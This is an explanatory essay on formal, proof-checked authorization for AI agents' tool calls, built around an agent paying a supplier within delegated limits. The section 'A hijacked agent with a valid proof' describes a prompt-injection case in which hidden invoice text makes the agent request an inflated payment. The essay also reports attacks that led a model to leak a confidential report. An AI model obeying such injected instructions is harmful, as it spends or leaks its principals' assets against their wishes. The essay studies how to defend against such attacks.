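The old objection to this approach was that proofs took too much work to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists how long some large ones used to take. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took about three person-years, and the seL4 operating system kernel took about twenty. A computer-checkable proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem, a major result in algebra, took six years.

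AI has greatly reduced the effort this takes. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had expected this to take several years, and Claude did it in 11 days, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Several dozen agents worked on the proof and produced 6 billion tokens of output. Anthropic reports that the version checked in August has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

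Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a map of the theorem statements and helped them decide what to prove next.

Language models make mistakes, but these matter much less when a checker tests their work. A wrong step wastes time, but the checker rejects it, and nobody has to read 13 million lines to find out whether the steps are valid. Cai and colleagues relied on this when they used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to develop the proofs for their own kernel checker. The proof connecting the checker's C code to its specification is 52,398 lines long. Lean checked all the proofs, so their correctness doesn't depend on the AI tools.

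The Fermat result makes it hard to argue that agents can't find the proofs a payment policy would require, though it doesn't measure the effort of proving that a payment is within budget, which is a vastly smaller task. The remaining burdens are the delay while an agent searches and the work of writing the policy down. Ciliberto and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the writing too. But Dana's company still has to decide for itself what its payment rules should be, whereas Claude started from a theorem whose statement mathematicians had agreed on for centuries.

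## Authorization as a derivation from signed statements

A proof that commitments stay under 2,000 EUR doesn't show that Dana's agent had the authority to pay Aurora. The evidence for that authority is a handful of signed statements from different people, none of which is sufficient alone. For example, Finance may have signed a statement about Dana, and Dana may have signed one about the agent. Somebody has to work out what the statements imply together.

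Access-control logic is a set of rules for deriving authorization from signed statements. Researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation developed it around 1990. Lampson and colleagues used it to analyse a system they had built, and Abadi, Burrows and colleagues worked out more of the mathematics in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993). A gate that uses this logic lets a payment run only if a particular statement, such as "Finance says pay Aurora 600 EUR", follows from the signed statements under the rules.

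### "Says" and "speaks for"

"A says s" means that principal A makes statement s, which can be a fact or a request. A request needs a truth value before it can appear in a proof, so Lampson and colleagues interpret "read file foo" as "it would be a good thing to read file foo". Similarly, "pay Aurora 600 EUR" becomes "it would be a good thing to pay Aurora 600 EUR".

"A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, B says too. A cryptographic key speaks for its owner, a member can speak for a group, and an agent can speak for the person who sent it.

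Lampson and colleagues explain that "A says s" means only that others can proceed as though A had uttered s, which A may never have seen. If Dana says s, and Dana says that s implies t, then Dana says t. Because of this rule, and because every principal says every theorem of the logic, Dana "says" many things without ever having considered them.

An agent that spoke for Dana without limit could request anything Dana could, including a change to the payroll. Abadi and colleagues limit this with roles. Dana would act "as supplier-payer", and the access list for each resource would define what that role may do. But someone has to add the role to every relevant list, and Dana may not have the right to edit them. Howell and Kotz (2000), in *A Formal Semantics for SPKI*, attach the limit to the delegation instead. (SPKI is an experimental internet scheme for delegating authority through signed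 certificates.) Their "B speaks for A regarding T" covers only the statements in a set T, such as payments to Aurora.

Four rules are enough for Dana's case:

| Rule | Given | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | A says (B speaks for A regarding T) | B speaks for A regarding T |
| Narrowing | B speaks for A regarding T, and T includes all of T′ | B speaks for A regarding T′ |
| Chaining | C speaks for B regarding T, and B speaks for A regarding T | C speaks for A regarding T |
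| Speaking | B speaks for A regarding T, B says s, and s is in T | A says s |

### The payment to Aurora, line by line

Suppose Finance, the department that owns the budget, lets Dana speak for it on payments under 1,000 EUR. Dana lets the agent speak for Dana on payments to Aurora, and the agent asks to pay 600 EUR.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance says (Dana speaks for Finance regarding payments under 1,000 EUR) | Credential from Finance |
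| 2 | Dana speaks for Finance regarding payments under 1,000 EUR | Handoff, line 1 |
| 3 | Dana says (the agent speaks for Dana regarding payments to Aurora) | Credential from Dana |
| 4 | The agent speaks for Dana regarding payments to Aurora | Handoff, line 3 |
| 5 | Dana speaks for Finance regarding payments to Aurora under 1,000 EUR | Narrowing, line 2 |
| 6 | The agent speaks for Dana regarding payments to Aurora under 1,000 EUR | Narrowing, line 4 |
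| 7 | The agent speaks for Finance regarding payments to Aurora under 1,000 EUR | Chaining, lines 6 and 5 |
| 8 | The agent says pay Aurora 600 EUR | Signed request |
| 9 | Finance says pay Aurora 600 EUR | Speaking, lines 7 and 8 |

The gate then applies a rule from its own policy, that Finance controls payments. "Finance controls s" is shorthand for "if Finance says s, then s". Together with line 9, this rule gives "pay Aurora 600 EUR", and the gate runs the call.

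The agent can make only payments that satisfy both limits. A request to pay Aurora 1,200 EUR would satisfy Dana's limit but not Finance's, and a request to pay another supplier 600 EUR would satisfy Finance's but not Dana's, so line 9 could not be derived for either. A checker would also accept a shorter proof that skips lines 5 to 7 and applies the speaking rule twice, first to derive "Dana says pay Aurora 600 EUR" and then to derive line 9.

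Lines 1, 3 and 8 each omit a step, because a signature gives the gate only "this key says…". To attribute a statement to Dana, the gate also needs "this key speaks for Dana", which usually comes from a certificate signed by an authority that the company trusts to match keys to people. If that authority certifies a thief's key as Dana's, the remaining lines still pass verification.

Suppose Dana never signed line 3. Lines 1, 2 and 8 still hold, but line 4 can't be derived, so nothing connects the agent to Dana or Finance. It wouldn't help for the agent to sign "the agent speaks for Dana" itself, because handoff lets a principal give away only its own authority. If Finance's credential were missing instead, the derivation would stop at "Dana says pay Aurora 600 EUR".

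The approved-supplier list can work the same way. If Finance lets Purchasing speak for it on supplier approvals, and Purchasing says that Aurora is approved, then Finance says that Aurora is approved.

### How far a delegation reaches

Lampson and colleagues justify handoff by noting that B could ask A to say s directly, with the same effect, provided A is competent and accessible. This condition matters with an AI agent, because Dana might well have refused to say "pay" after looking at the invoice, and handoff lets the agent say it without Dana looking.

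Handoff is also too strong for groups. Suppose every clerk in the department speaks for Finance without restriction. Any clerk could then say "my cousin speaks for Finance", which would count as Finance saying it, and handoff would make it true. For this reason, Abadi and colleagues do not adopt handoff as a general axiom. Howell and Kotz let each system assume only the instances it needs. For example, Dana's company might accept handoffs in Finance's name only if they are signed with the finance director's key.

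Line 1 lets Dana speak for Finance only about payments, so Dana can't make Finance say "the agent speaks for Finance." But Dana can let the agent speak for Dana, and the agent's payment requests then count as Dana's. Under these rules, Finance can't trust Dana's payment requests while refusing those of Dana's delegates.

Finance can list the compound principal "the agent for Dana" separately from Dana on its access list, and refuse it or give it a lower limit. Abadi and colleagues require a delegation from Dana for any request made in that name. In their example, a file server refuses to let a workstation known to be malicious read a user's files, even if the user has logged in there.

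### Letting the requester find the proof

The nine lines above are easy to find, but larger cases can be hard. Abadi and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide every question in their full calculus, and that even a narrower version of the access-control problem takes exponential time. One solution is to restrict the policy language enough that the gate can decide every request itself. Abadi and colleagues describe a version with a fast algorithm.

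*Proof-carrying authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) instead uses a logic so expressive that it has no decision procedure. Users must therefore submit a proof with each request, and the server only checks it, as in proof-carrying code. The same expressiveness makes the logic general enough to implement several existing schemes, including SPKI and X.509, the certificate standard behind secure websites.

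Their logic is a higher-order logic, which means that it can make claims about all statements or all properties, as well as about individual things. This makes it possible to define "says" and "speaks for" instead of building them in. Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, treat a principal A as a property of statements, so that A(G) means roughly that A has asserted G. They then define:

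A says F ≡ ∃G. A(G) ∧ (G → F)

A speaksfor B ≡ ∀F. (A says F) → (B says F)

The first line means that A says F if A has asserted some G that implies F. The second means that B says everything A says.

Rules about these notions then become theorems. One example is the rule that if A says F, and F implies H, then A says H. If A says F, then by definition A has asserted some G that implies F. Since F implies H, G also implies H, so A says H.

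Dana's company could define limited delegation in the same way:

B speaksfor A regarding T ≡ ∀F. T(F) → ((B says F) → (A says F))

Narrowing, chaining and speaking all follow from this in a line or two, but handoff doesn't, so the company would have to add it for the principals it chooses. Bauer and colleagues build a form of handoff into names. The Registrar owns a principal such as "the Registrar's CS101" and controls which people speak for it.

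A company and its bank don't have to agree on a policy language, but they do have to agree on the statement that a proof must establish. The bank's checker needs only the core logic, which consists of the standard rules of higher-order logic plus four rules about signatures, time and implication inside "says". Everything the company defines in that logic is an abbreviation that the checker can expand.

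### The 2002 web system

Bauer and colleagues built a working version for web pages. In their example, Bob teaches CS101 and has posted the answers to a midterm. Only his students may read them, and only after 8 p.m. Alice, a student, asks for the page at 9 p.m.

1. The server refuses and returns a challenge, which is the statement that Alice must prove: the server says it is OK to read this page in this session.
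2. A program on Alice's computer signs a request to read the page and looks for a proof, but finds none. It asks the server who may read the page.
3. The server returns a signed rule: after 8 p.m., if a CS101 student says it is OK to read the page, then it is OK.
4. Alice's program still can't connect Alice to CS101. The Registrar's key comes with a web address where the Registrar publishes signed statements, and one of them states that Alice speaks for "the Registrar's CS101" until the end of the semester.
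5. The program now finds a proof and sends it. The server checks it and returns the page.

A proof in this format can include axioms, so a dishonest client could submit the challenge itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one step. Before checking the logic, the server rejects any axiom the client supplies, verifies each signature, reads the clock itself, and adds the axioms corresponding to the signatures and the time. It also checks that the proof proves the challenge, since a valid proof of something else would not authorize the request.

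| Situation | Time to fetch the page |
|---|---|
| Neither side has anything stored | 3,219 ms |
| Alice has used the site before (typical case) | 989 ms |
| Alice's computer already holds every credential | 600 ms |
| Alice has already proved access in this session | 175 ms |
| No access control | 50 ms |

Each extra delegation in the chain would add about 0.6 seconds, because the program has to fail, fetch another credential and try again. Finding a proof took at least 200 ms, and longer as the program collected more facts. Bauer and colleagues blamed much of this on their general-purpose prover, which they thought was more than ten times slower than necessary.

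Even these times from 2002 would be acceptable for paying suppliers, but the 175 ms case doesn't apply to payments. It relies on the server's record that Alice has already proved this exact challenge. Reusing that proof is fine for rereading a page, but it could allow an invoice to be paid twice.

The system also must not reveal the policy to everyone who asks, since a list of suppliers or a rule about who may pay whom can be sensitive. Bauer and colleagues make clients prove they have access to a directory before they can see the rules for files inside it. The server also issues the same challenge whether or not a page exists, so the challenge doesn't reveal which pages exist.

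Alice's program had to gather every credential itself. In 2005 Bauer, Garriss and Reiter proposed distributed proving, which lets the requester hand part of the proof to a party better placed to complete it. They found that this took fewer network requests and interrupted users less often than proving everything on one machine. An agent that lacked line 3 could send that part of the proof to a program that holds Dana's key, and the program could ask Dana whether to sign.

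### What does "says" commit anyone to?

Researchers still disagree about what "says" means, and the choice affects which payments go through.

Under the definition that Bauer and colleagues use, a principal who has asserted anything says every true statement, because any assertion implies every true statement. Suppose Dana signs "if commitments are below 1,400 EUR, pay Aurora 600 EUR", and commitments are 1,300 EUR. Then Dana says "pay Aurora 600 EUR", even if Dana doesn't know the total.

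Lampson and colleagues have a stricter rule, under which Dana automatically says only the theorems of the logic. The total in the accounts is not a theorem, so a proof of "Dana says pay" would also need "Dana says commitments are 1,300 EUR", perhaps through an accounts system that speaks for Dana on such matters. The stricter rule seems better for payments because the proof must identify whose figure Dana is relying on.

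Hirsch and Clarkson (2013), in *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic*, interpret "says" as belief. Each principal has a worldview, a set of statements closed under logical consequence, and says exactly what is in it. Logicians more often describe "says" through possible worlds, where a principal says a statement if it holds in every world the principal considers possible. Hirsch and Clarkson object that real principals don't reason this way, but instead start from things like signed messages they have received.

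They also found that two existing authorization logics can prove a formula that is invalid under their semantics. They think no logic should prove this formula if the parties have no agreed view of the system's state. One of the two logics had already been proved sound under a different semantics. A soundness proof shows that a logic's rules fit a particular meaning of "says", so two logics can both be sound and still give different results for the same request.

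In *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2023), "says" can refer to what a principal has publicly stated, whatever the principal's state of mind. This reading fits an AI agent better, because a gate can verify what the agent signed but not what, if anything, it believes.

They also point out a serious limitation of proof-carrying authorization. A requester can prove that someone said something by presenting the signed statement, but can't prove that someone did not say something, because the requester may have left out another statement. In their example, a professor wants a PhD student to have access to a resource unless a postdoc objects, but the student can't prove that the postdoc hasn't objected. Dana's company would have the same problem with a rule like "pay unless the auditor has objected". The company could keep all objections on one server that the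 gate consults, or have the gate ask the auditor. It could also change the rule to require the auditor's signed approval, but then every payment would be blocked whenever the auditor is on holiday.

These logics are monotonic, so extra credentials can make new conclusions provable but never remove old ones. A valid proof for Aurora therefore shows that this payment follows from the credentials, but doesn't rule out that a disastrous payment follows from them too. Ruling that out requires analysing the whole policy, including statements that nobody has signed yet. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) studies what a policy guarantees however pending decisions turn out and whatever rules people add later. In one example, a conference hasn't yet chosen its chair from three candidates, and the organisers want to know that whoever is chosen won't be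 able to review a certain paper.

### A hijacked agent with a valid proof

Suppose Aurora sends an invoice for 600 EUR, and a dishonest employee there hides text in it telling the agent to pay 990 EUR. The model follows the hidden instruction, and the software around it signs the request as usual. Line 8 becomes "the agent says pay Aurora 990 EUR". Since 990 is less than 1,000, every other line still holds, and the derivation ends in "Finance says pay Aurora 990 EUR". The proof is valid, so the gate runs the payment.

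The derivation correctly establishes that the request follows from these credentials under these rules. "Finance says" does not mean that anyone in Finance wanted to pay 990 EUR, and nobody did. In the reading that Lampson and colleagues give to requests, the gate has derived that paying 990 EUR would be a good thing. The false premise is that Finance controls payments, because it implies that every payment request attributed to Finance through the chain is a good one.

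The credentials do limit the damage. The injected text can't cause a payment to anyone except Aurora, or a single payment of 1,000 EUR or more. It could, however, lead the agent to request 990 EUR ten times, and each request would have a valid proof.

Some authorization logics have a noninterference theorem, which informally guarantees that Alice's beliefs can affect what is provable about Bob's beliefs only if Bob trusts Alice. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for a logic with all the usual connectives, with proofs checked by computer. This guarantee is valuable when many parties can sign statements. If Finance doesn't trust a stranger, the stranger can submit any number of signed claims about Finance without affecting what is provable about Finance's beliefs.

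But Aurora didn't sign any claim about Finance, and no credential lets Aurora speak for anyone. The invoice affected the payment through the language model, which read it and produced a request. The proof contains only that request, as something the agent says. Noninterference covers influence that passes through the logic, so it doesn't cover the invoice's effect on the model.

The logic has a construction called quoting for recording where a request came from. "The agent quoting Dana says pay" means that the agent says that Dana says pay. Lampson and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean Dana said it, because the agent could be mistaken or lying. A hijacked agent could attribute Aurora's instruction to Dana.

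Hirsch and colleagues attach labels to "says", which can mark a statement as having low or high integrity. In one of their examples, a web application marks everything users type as low-integrity because it might contain an SQL injection attack. A special rule promotes the input to high integrity after a sanitizing function has neutralized any attack. A payment gate could likewise give a low-integrity label to every request the model makes after reading an outside document. Promoting those requests is harder, because nobody has a function that reliably removes malicious instructions from text a model will read. The company could instead promote a request only if it matches a purchase order signed by someone who never saw the invoice. Hirsch and colleagues caution that promotion rules can let information flow in unintended ways, and they weaken their noninterference guarantee to allow for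 these rules.

Another option is to require two signatures. The logic treats "A and B" as a principal that says only what both of them say. Finance could give authority over payments to Dana and the warehouse jointly, so that line 9 would also need the warehouse to say "pay Aurora 990 EUR". Someone at the warehouse who had counted the delivered goods might notice they were worth 600 EUR. But if the warehouse used its own agent, and that agent read the same invoice, the hidden text might fool both agents, and the proof would still check.

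## Permissions that expire, are revoked or are used up

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain premises, and that stays true even if the permission later changes. Finance may have given Dana authority only until the end of the year, Dana may withdraw the agent's delegation, or the agent may already have paid for the order. If hidden text leads Dana's agent to request a 990 EUR payment ten times, each request can have a valid proof, because the derivation doesn't record the earlier payments.

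A system that relies on proofs has to deal with four ways in which a permission can end:

| What ends the permission | Example | How it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry: a date set in advance | Finance's credential covers 2026 only | The statement to be proved includes a time |
| State condition: a fact that must hold at the moment of use | The agent may pay Aurora only while its account is marked active | The gate tests the fact when the call arrives |
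| Revocation: the issuer withdraws a credential early | Dana cancels the agent's delegation in November | The gate looks for the credential in a list of withdrawn ones |
| Use: the authority covers a fixed number of uses | One purchase order covers one payment | The logic counts uses within a proof, and a shared record counts them across proofs |

### Time and state

*A Proof-Carrying File System* (Garg and Pfenning, 2010) describes PCFS, a Linux file system that grants access to a file based on a proof. Its logic adds a time interval to statements, so that "s @ [u₁, u₂]" means that s holds from time u₁ to time u₂. Every credential has such an interval, and a user who wants to read a file at time u must prove that the administrator says the user may read it at u.

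Suppose Finance's credential for Dana runs from January to December 2026, and Dana's credential for the agent runs from October 2026 to March 2027. Both credentials hold from October to December 2026, so the agent can prove that, at any time in those months, Finance says to pay Aurora. The proof is still valid in January 2027, but it doesn't meet the gate's requirement then because it covers only those three months.

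A PCFS policy can also include state conditions, such as who owns a file or whether it has a "secret" label, which the system tests only at the moment of access. A rule therefore can't refer directly to the label a file had last March. If a rule depends on a past event, some evidence of the event must still exist when the user asks for access. Garg and Pfenning prefer this to having the file system remember its whole history, because policy writers then have to specify which evidence they need. For example, if Dana's company required goods to arrive before payment, it could require a signed delivery note.

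### Checking a proof before it is needed

A busy file system performs several thousand operations per second, and an earlier version of PCFS that checked a proof for every access was visibly slow. PCFS therefore uses a separate trusted program, the verifier, to check the proof and its signatures in advance. The verifier then issues a signed capability, which the file system can check about a hundred times faster than the proof.

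The verifier doesn't know when the user will open the file, or what state the system will be in by then. It checks everything else and copies the open questions into the capability as conditions. For the payment to Aurora, such a capability would contain:

- **The right:** the agent may pay Aurora 600 EUR.
- **State conditions:** Aurora's account is active.
- **Time conditions:** the time of use is between 1 October and 31 December 2026.
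- **A signature** from the verifier.

When the request arrives, the gate checks the signature, reads the clock and tests the conditions. Garg and Pfenning proved that this procedure accepts a proof exactly when a full check at the time of access would. Checking early therefore doesn't change the decision as far as time and state are concerned.

In one benchmark, testing the conditions took about 15 microseconds when the capability was already in memory and about 146 microseconds when the system first had to read it from a file. Unpacking, compiling and deleting the source code of OpenSSL, a cryptography library, took 126 seconds, compared with 114 seconds on a similar file system without the checks.

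Supplier payments don't need this speed, but they could still benefit from splitting the work, with one machine checking proofs and another, closer to the bank, testing the conditions. The capability above would be dangerous for payments, however, because it doesn't limit the number of uses. The agent could present it every day until the end of December and pay Aurora 600 EUR each time.

### Withdrawing a credential

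An agent can't prove that Dana hasn't withdrawn a delegation, just as it can't prove that an auditor hasn't objected, so someone has to keep a list of revoked credentials and check it.

Garg and Pfenning outlined two ways to do this but built neither. The file system could look up every credential behind a capability at each access, which makes revocation immediate but slows access. Or the verifier could consult the list and issue short-lived capabilities, which keeps access fast, but a revoked permission may remain usable until the capability expires. If capabilities lasted ten minutes, an agent could keep paying for up to ten minutes after Dana cancelled its delegation.

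*A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates* (Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning, 2011) presents a successor, LPCFS, that checks the list at each access. Looking up one credential added about half a millisecond to an operation that took 2.6 milliseconds, and each further credential added about 0.02 milliseconds. Varying the length of the list from 1,000 to 10,000 entries made almost no difference.

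Their logic does not represent revocation. If Dana cancels the delegation, the agent's old proof still passes a check of its logic and signatures, and a bank that received only the proof could not tell that she had cancelled. The bank would need access to the list, or would have to accept only credentials issued very recently.

### Credentials that can be spent

In ordinary logic a proof can use a premise any number of times. This is fine for "Dana works in Finance" but wrong for "here is 10 USD". Linear logic treats some premises as resources that a proof uses up. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues (2007), in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, use it for authority that someone can exercise only a limited number of times. Their basic statement has the form

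Γ; Δ ⊢ F

and means that F follows from using each premise in Δ exactly once and the premises in Γ as often as necessary. Standing delegations belong in Γ, and a credential worth 10 USD belongs in Δ. A proof that spends that credential twice to make a 20 USD purchase fails the check.

However, the agent could also put the same credential into two separate proofs, each of which would pass. Preventing this requires a record that both proofs must go through. Bowers and colleagues mark credentials as used in a separate step, after the agent's software has found a proof and before the gate checks it. If the gate marked them during the check, nobody could tell whether a proof was valid just by examining it, because the answer would depend on what had happened elsewhere. If the agent's software marked them while searching for a proof, the many failed attempts would soon use up every credential.

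In their example, Alice is out of town and wants to let Bob, a student, into her office once to borrow a book.

1. Alice signs a consumable credential letting Bob open the door. The credential names a ratifier, an online service that keeps count of its uses.
2. Bob asks the door to open, and it returns a challenge containing a number that it will never use again.
3. Bob's phone finds a proof and sends it to the ratifier.
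4. If the credential is unused, the ratifier records the use and signs a statement that covers the credential, the proof and the challenge.
5. The door checks the proof and the ratifier's statement, and opens.

Bob can't reuse the statement later, because the door will issue a different challenge, and the ratifier won't sign a second time.

The same method limits the damage the hijacked agent can do. If Purchasing issued one consumable credential per order, and each payment to Aurora required one, the agent could make at most one bad payment per order.

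A proof may need several consumable credentials with different ratifiers. For example, a buyer might spend the money for a cinema ticket just as the last seat goes to someone else. Bowers and colleagues require that either every ratifier records the use or none does, and they ensure this using a protocol from research on contract signing. The number of messages grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers, but they expect a typical proof to need at most two ratifiers.

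Morgenstern and colleagues avoid that protocol by keeping all use-once credentials in one database. This is simpler, but the parties have to share the database. An access that depended on one such credential took 156 milliseconds instead of 2.6, because the system had to write to the database. The delay would matter little for a supplier payment, and each credential causes it only once.

### Statements about programs in Nexus

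The credentials so far mostly concern people and what they permit. In *Logical Attestation*, Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011) base authorization on signed statements about how programs behave. They built an operating system around this idea, called Nexus, which they describe as running on ordinary PC processors paired with secure coprocessors (separate chips for security functions). A remote party can trust software because of a statement about its properties, without insisting on one particular version. For example, Dana's bank could accept any company's gate that came with a trusted statement that it enforces a spending limit.

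Nexus also handles changing conditions, since its credentials can refer to the current time, the resources available or past events. Garg and Pfenning note that its gate checks each proof directly, without the intermediate capability that PCFS uses.

Morgenstern and colleagues criticize how Nexus handles use-once credentials. The gate tracks them, but the logic treats them like any others. A program searching for a proof may therefore use such a credential twice, find that every step is valid, and still have its request refused. Because the gate refuses the request, this isn't a security hole, but an agent would waste effort on proofs that could never succeed, and a checker that used only the logic couldn't explain the refusal. In linear logic, the same mistake makes the proof invalid, so the agent can find it before sending the request.

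### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

Permissions with limited uses cause another problem when someone edits the policy, because even widening a permission can stop an agent from doing something it could do before.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for AI agents and a gate with a core written in Lean. The gate decides each call itself, without a proof from the agent, and the proofs concern the gate's code and changes to the policy. Each permission specifies an action, a set of resources, the allowed arguments and a quota, the number of times the agent may use it. A call must satisfy two lists of permissions, one for the user and one set by the application. In each list, the gate counts the call against the first matching permission with quota left.

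Suppose an agent has a list of two single-use permissions, the first to delete object B and the second to delete object A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object.

| Calls | Original list: (1) B once, (2) A once | Widened list: (1) A or B once, (2) A once |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A uses 2 and B uses 1, so both run | A uses 1, and B fails |
| B, then A | B uses 1 and A uses 2, so both run | B uses 1 and A uses 2, so both run |
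| A, then A | The first uses 2, and the second fails | The first uses 1 and the second uses 2, so both run |

After the change, a legitimate workflow fails and the agent can delete A twice. A developer could easily miss both effects because each deletion is still permitted on its own, and a test passes if it deletes B first.

A gate with a better rule for choosing which permission to use could let this workflow finish, but no rule works in every case unless the later requests are known in advance. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each allows one use. The agent starts with A. If the gate uses the first permission, a later request for B will fail, and if it uses the second, a later request for C will fail. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this result to Barth and Mitchell, who found it in 2006 while studying licences for digital media. A better rule would still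 let the agent delete A twice.

### Certifying a change to the policy

A revision preserves workflows if every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed is still allowed under the new one, assuming that the tools return the same results. Testing every sequence is often impossible because there may be infinitely many. Agenra instead looks for a simulation, a relation R between the uses recorded under the old list and those recorded under the new list. R must meet two conditions:

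- R contains the starting pair, in which the agent has used nothing under either list.
- Take any pair (u, u′) in R and any call that the old list can charge, moving its record from u to v. The new list must also be able to charge the call, moving its record from u′ to some v′, and (v, v′) must be in R.

If such a relation exists, the new list can match the old one call by call, however long the sequence.

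No such relation exists for the widened list. Both lists start with one use left on each permission. After the agent deletes A, the old list has a use left on its first permission, and the new list has one left on its second. R would have to contain this pair of states. But the old list still allows the agent to delete B and the new list doesn't, so the second condition fails.

Raising B's quota from one use to two passes the check. Let R contain every pair of old and new permission lists in which each new permission has at least as many uses left as its old counterpart. Whenever the old list has a use available for a call, the new list does too, and the pair is still in R after that use is deducted from both.

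As in proof-carrying code, an untrusted program proposes the relation and a checker, here written in Lean, tests it. Some changes don't need a search for a relation, because a general theorem shows that they preserve workflows. These changes are raising quotas, adding permissions at the end and swapping neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. Lean only has to confirm that a change is one of these.

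Shivakumar and colleagues tested the method on 51 revisions they wrote themselves, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separate program explored every allowed sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved the workflows and 30 did not. The checks certified none of the 30 and all of the 21, using the general theorem for 16 and a simulation for the other five.

The second figure is expected from the proofs, since a sound checker can't certify a revision that loses a workflow. The first is more informative because the checker can reject harmless revisions, but it rejected none here. However, the revisions were small and weren't sampled from changes that developers actually make. The only real change studied was a simple one, in which Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps, raised its free quota from five messages to ten. Agenra certified the increase.

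A certificate shows only that a revision lost nothing useful. Two of the certified revisions broke the test's separate safety rules. In another test, the agent was supposed to send the public parts of a report to Alice once. Raising the sending quota from one to two preserved every workflow but also let the agent send the report twice, which the owner may not have wanted.

Agenra's advantage over simpler gates seems to come from these checks on revisions. In trials of the report task, fixed attacks led an unguarded Qwen model to send the confidential version in 15 of 20 episodes. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand for comparison. Under attack, the model completed only five of the 20 tasks, whether it had Agenra, the handwritten guard or no guard.

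### Between the check and the payment

A correct decision can be out of date by the time the tool runs. In the seconds after the gate approves the call, Dana might revoke the delegation or another payment might go through. Some conditions are unaffected by the delay because later events cannot make them false, but another payment could make "commitments are at 1,300 EUR" false.

By default, PCFS checks permission when a program opens a file but not each time the program reads from it, so a program that opens a file just before its permission expires can continue reading. An administrator can turn on a check for every read, which made little difference to speed as long as the capabilities were in memory.

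LPCFS marks use-once credentials as used before it grants access. In a single database transaction that no other request can interrupt, it confirms that nobody has revoked the standing credentials and that the use-once credentials are unused, then marks the use-once credentials as used. If the system crashes after this transaction but before granting access, the user loses a credential and gets no access, but an administrator can restore the credential from the logs. If LPCFS granted access first, a crash could give the user access without using up the credential.

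Wu and colleagues also tested revoking a grant at the moment an agent redeems it. A grant in their system starts as "issued" and ends permanently as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". All 100 tests ended in a valid final state. But if the redemption goes through first and the payment order reaches the bank, revoking the grant afterwards won't return the money.

### Failed calls and retries

Suppose the gate allows the 600 EUR payment to Aurora, but the connection to the bank then times out. The timeout doesn't show whether the bank received the order. If the agent tries again, Aurora may get paid twice.

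Agenra deducts from the quota before the tool runs and never restores it, even if the tool reports a failure. With a quota of one, the gate then blocks a retry. This prevents a double payment, but if the bank never received the order, Aurora goes unpaid until a person steps in. Dyad instead restores the quota when a message fails, which is reasonable for chat, where an extra message does little harm.

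Agenra's approach seems the better default for payments. After a timeout, Dana's company could count the 600 EUR and the possible 20 EUR fee against the cap until the bank confirms that it didn't pay. The agent might then have to delay other payments that would otherwise have fitted within the cap.

### Two calls at once

Suppose the agent sends two requests at the same moment, each to pay 600 EUR to an approved supplier. The gate handles them in parallel and finds commitments of 1,300 EUR both times. Either payment alone would keep the total within the cap, so the gate allows both, and the total exceeds the cap.

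Agenra avoids this by handling one call at a time. A lock prevents the next call from starting until the gate has processed the result of the previous one, and the proofs about revisions also depend on this. As a result, a slow response from the bank holds up everything else the agent is doing. The guarantees also cover only a single task, so if Dana started two agents on separate tasks, each with its own quota, neither gate would count the other agent's payments.

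LPCFS locks its database only while it checks and marks the credentials. A payment gate could do the same by reserving 620 EUR in a shared record before it contacts the bank. When the gate checked the second request, the record would already show commitments of 1,920 EUR, and the gate would refuse the request while the first payment was still in progress.

Agenra can't express Dana's cap directly, because its quotas count uses, not euros. With 700 EUR left, Dana could allow one payment of up to 680 EUR, which leaves room for the fee. But after one payment of 300 EUR, that rule would block another of the same amount, although the two together would bring commitments to at most 1,940 EUR.

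## Proofs about what a tool call will do

A hijacked agent that requests 990 EUR for Aurora can prove that the payment is authorized, because the proof only shows who delegated authority to whom. The proof would still be valid if the entire budget had been spent.

The cap concerns the payment's effects. With the largest fee, a 990 EUR payment could bring commitments to 2,310 EUR, so nobody can prove that commitments will stay within the 2,000 EUR cap. A proof about effects can't replace the credentials, though, because it would still be valid if Dana cancelled the agent's delegation.

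Proof-Carrying Contracts, the framework that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, requires a proof about effects for every tool call.

### The parts of a contract

A contract in this framework is a set of formal definitions that the parties agree on before the agent starts work. Four of them determine what the agent must prove:

| Part | Meaning | For Dana's payments |
|---|---|---|
| State s | What the tools would report, at one moment, about everything the contract covers | The total committed, c |
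| Constraint C(s) | True if state s complies with the contract | c ≤ 2,000 |
| View(s) | The part of s that the agent can see | c |
| Tool model D(i, s, s′) | True if a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′ | c′ = c, or c′ = c + amount + 20 |

The tool model replaces the tool's code. Suppose the payment tool writes the amount plus the largest possible fee, 20 EUR, in a ledger before it instructs the bank. If c is the total of the ledger entries, the model lists two possible results of a payment, which are that c stays the same or that it rises by the amount plus 20 EUR.

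A tool model describes the whole call, including the moments before it finishes, because the cap has to hold throughout. It also has to allow for changes the call doesn't cause, such as new mail arriving or a price changing. The model can be imprecise as long as it includes every state that can occur. Including impossible states may block some safe calls, but omitting a possible one may let a harmful call through.

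### The obligation

The obligation is the exact statement that the agent must prove before the gate will run a call. For a call with input i and a view v, it is:

∀s. (View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) → [(∃s′. D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′. D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))]

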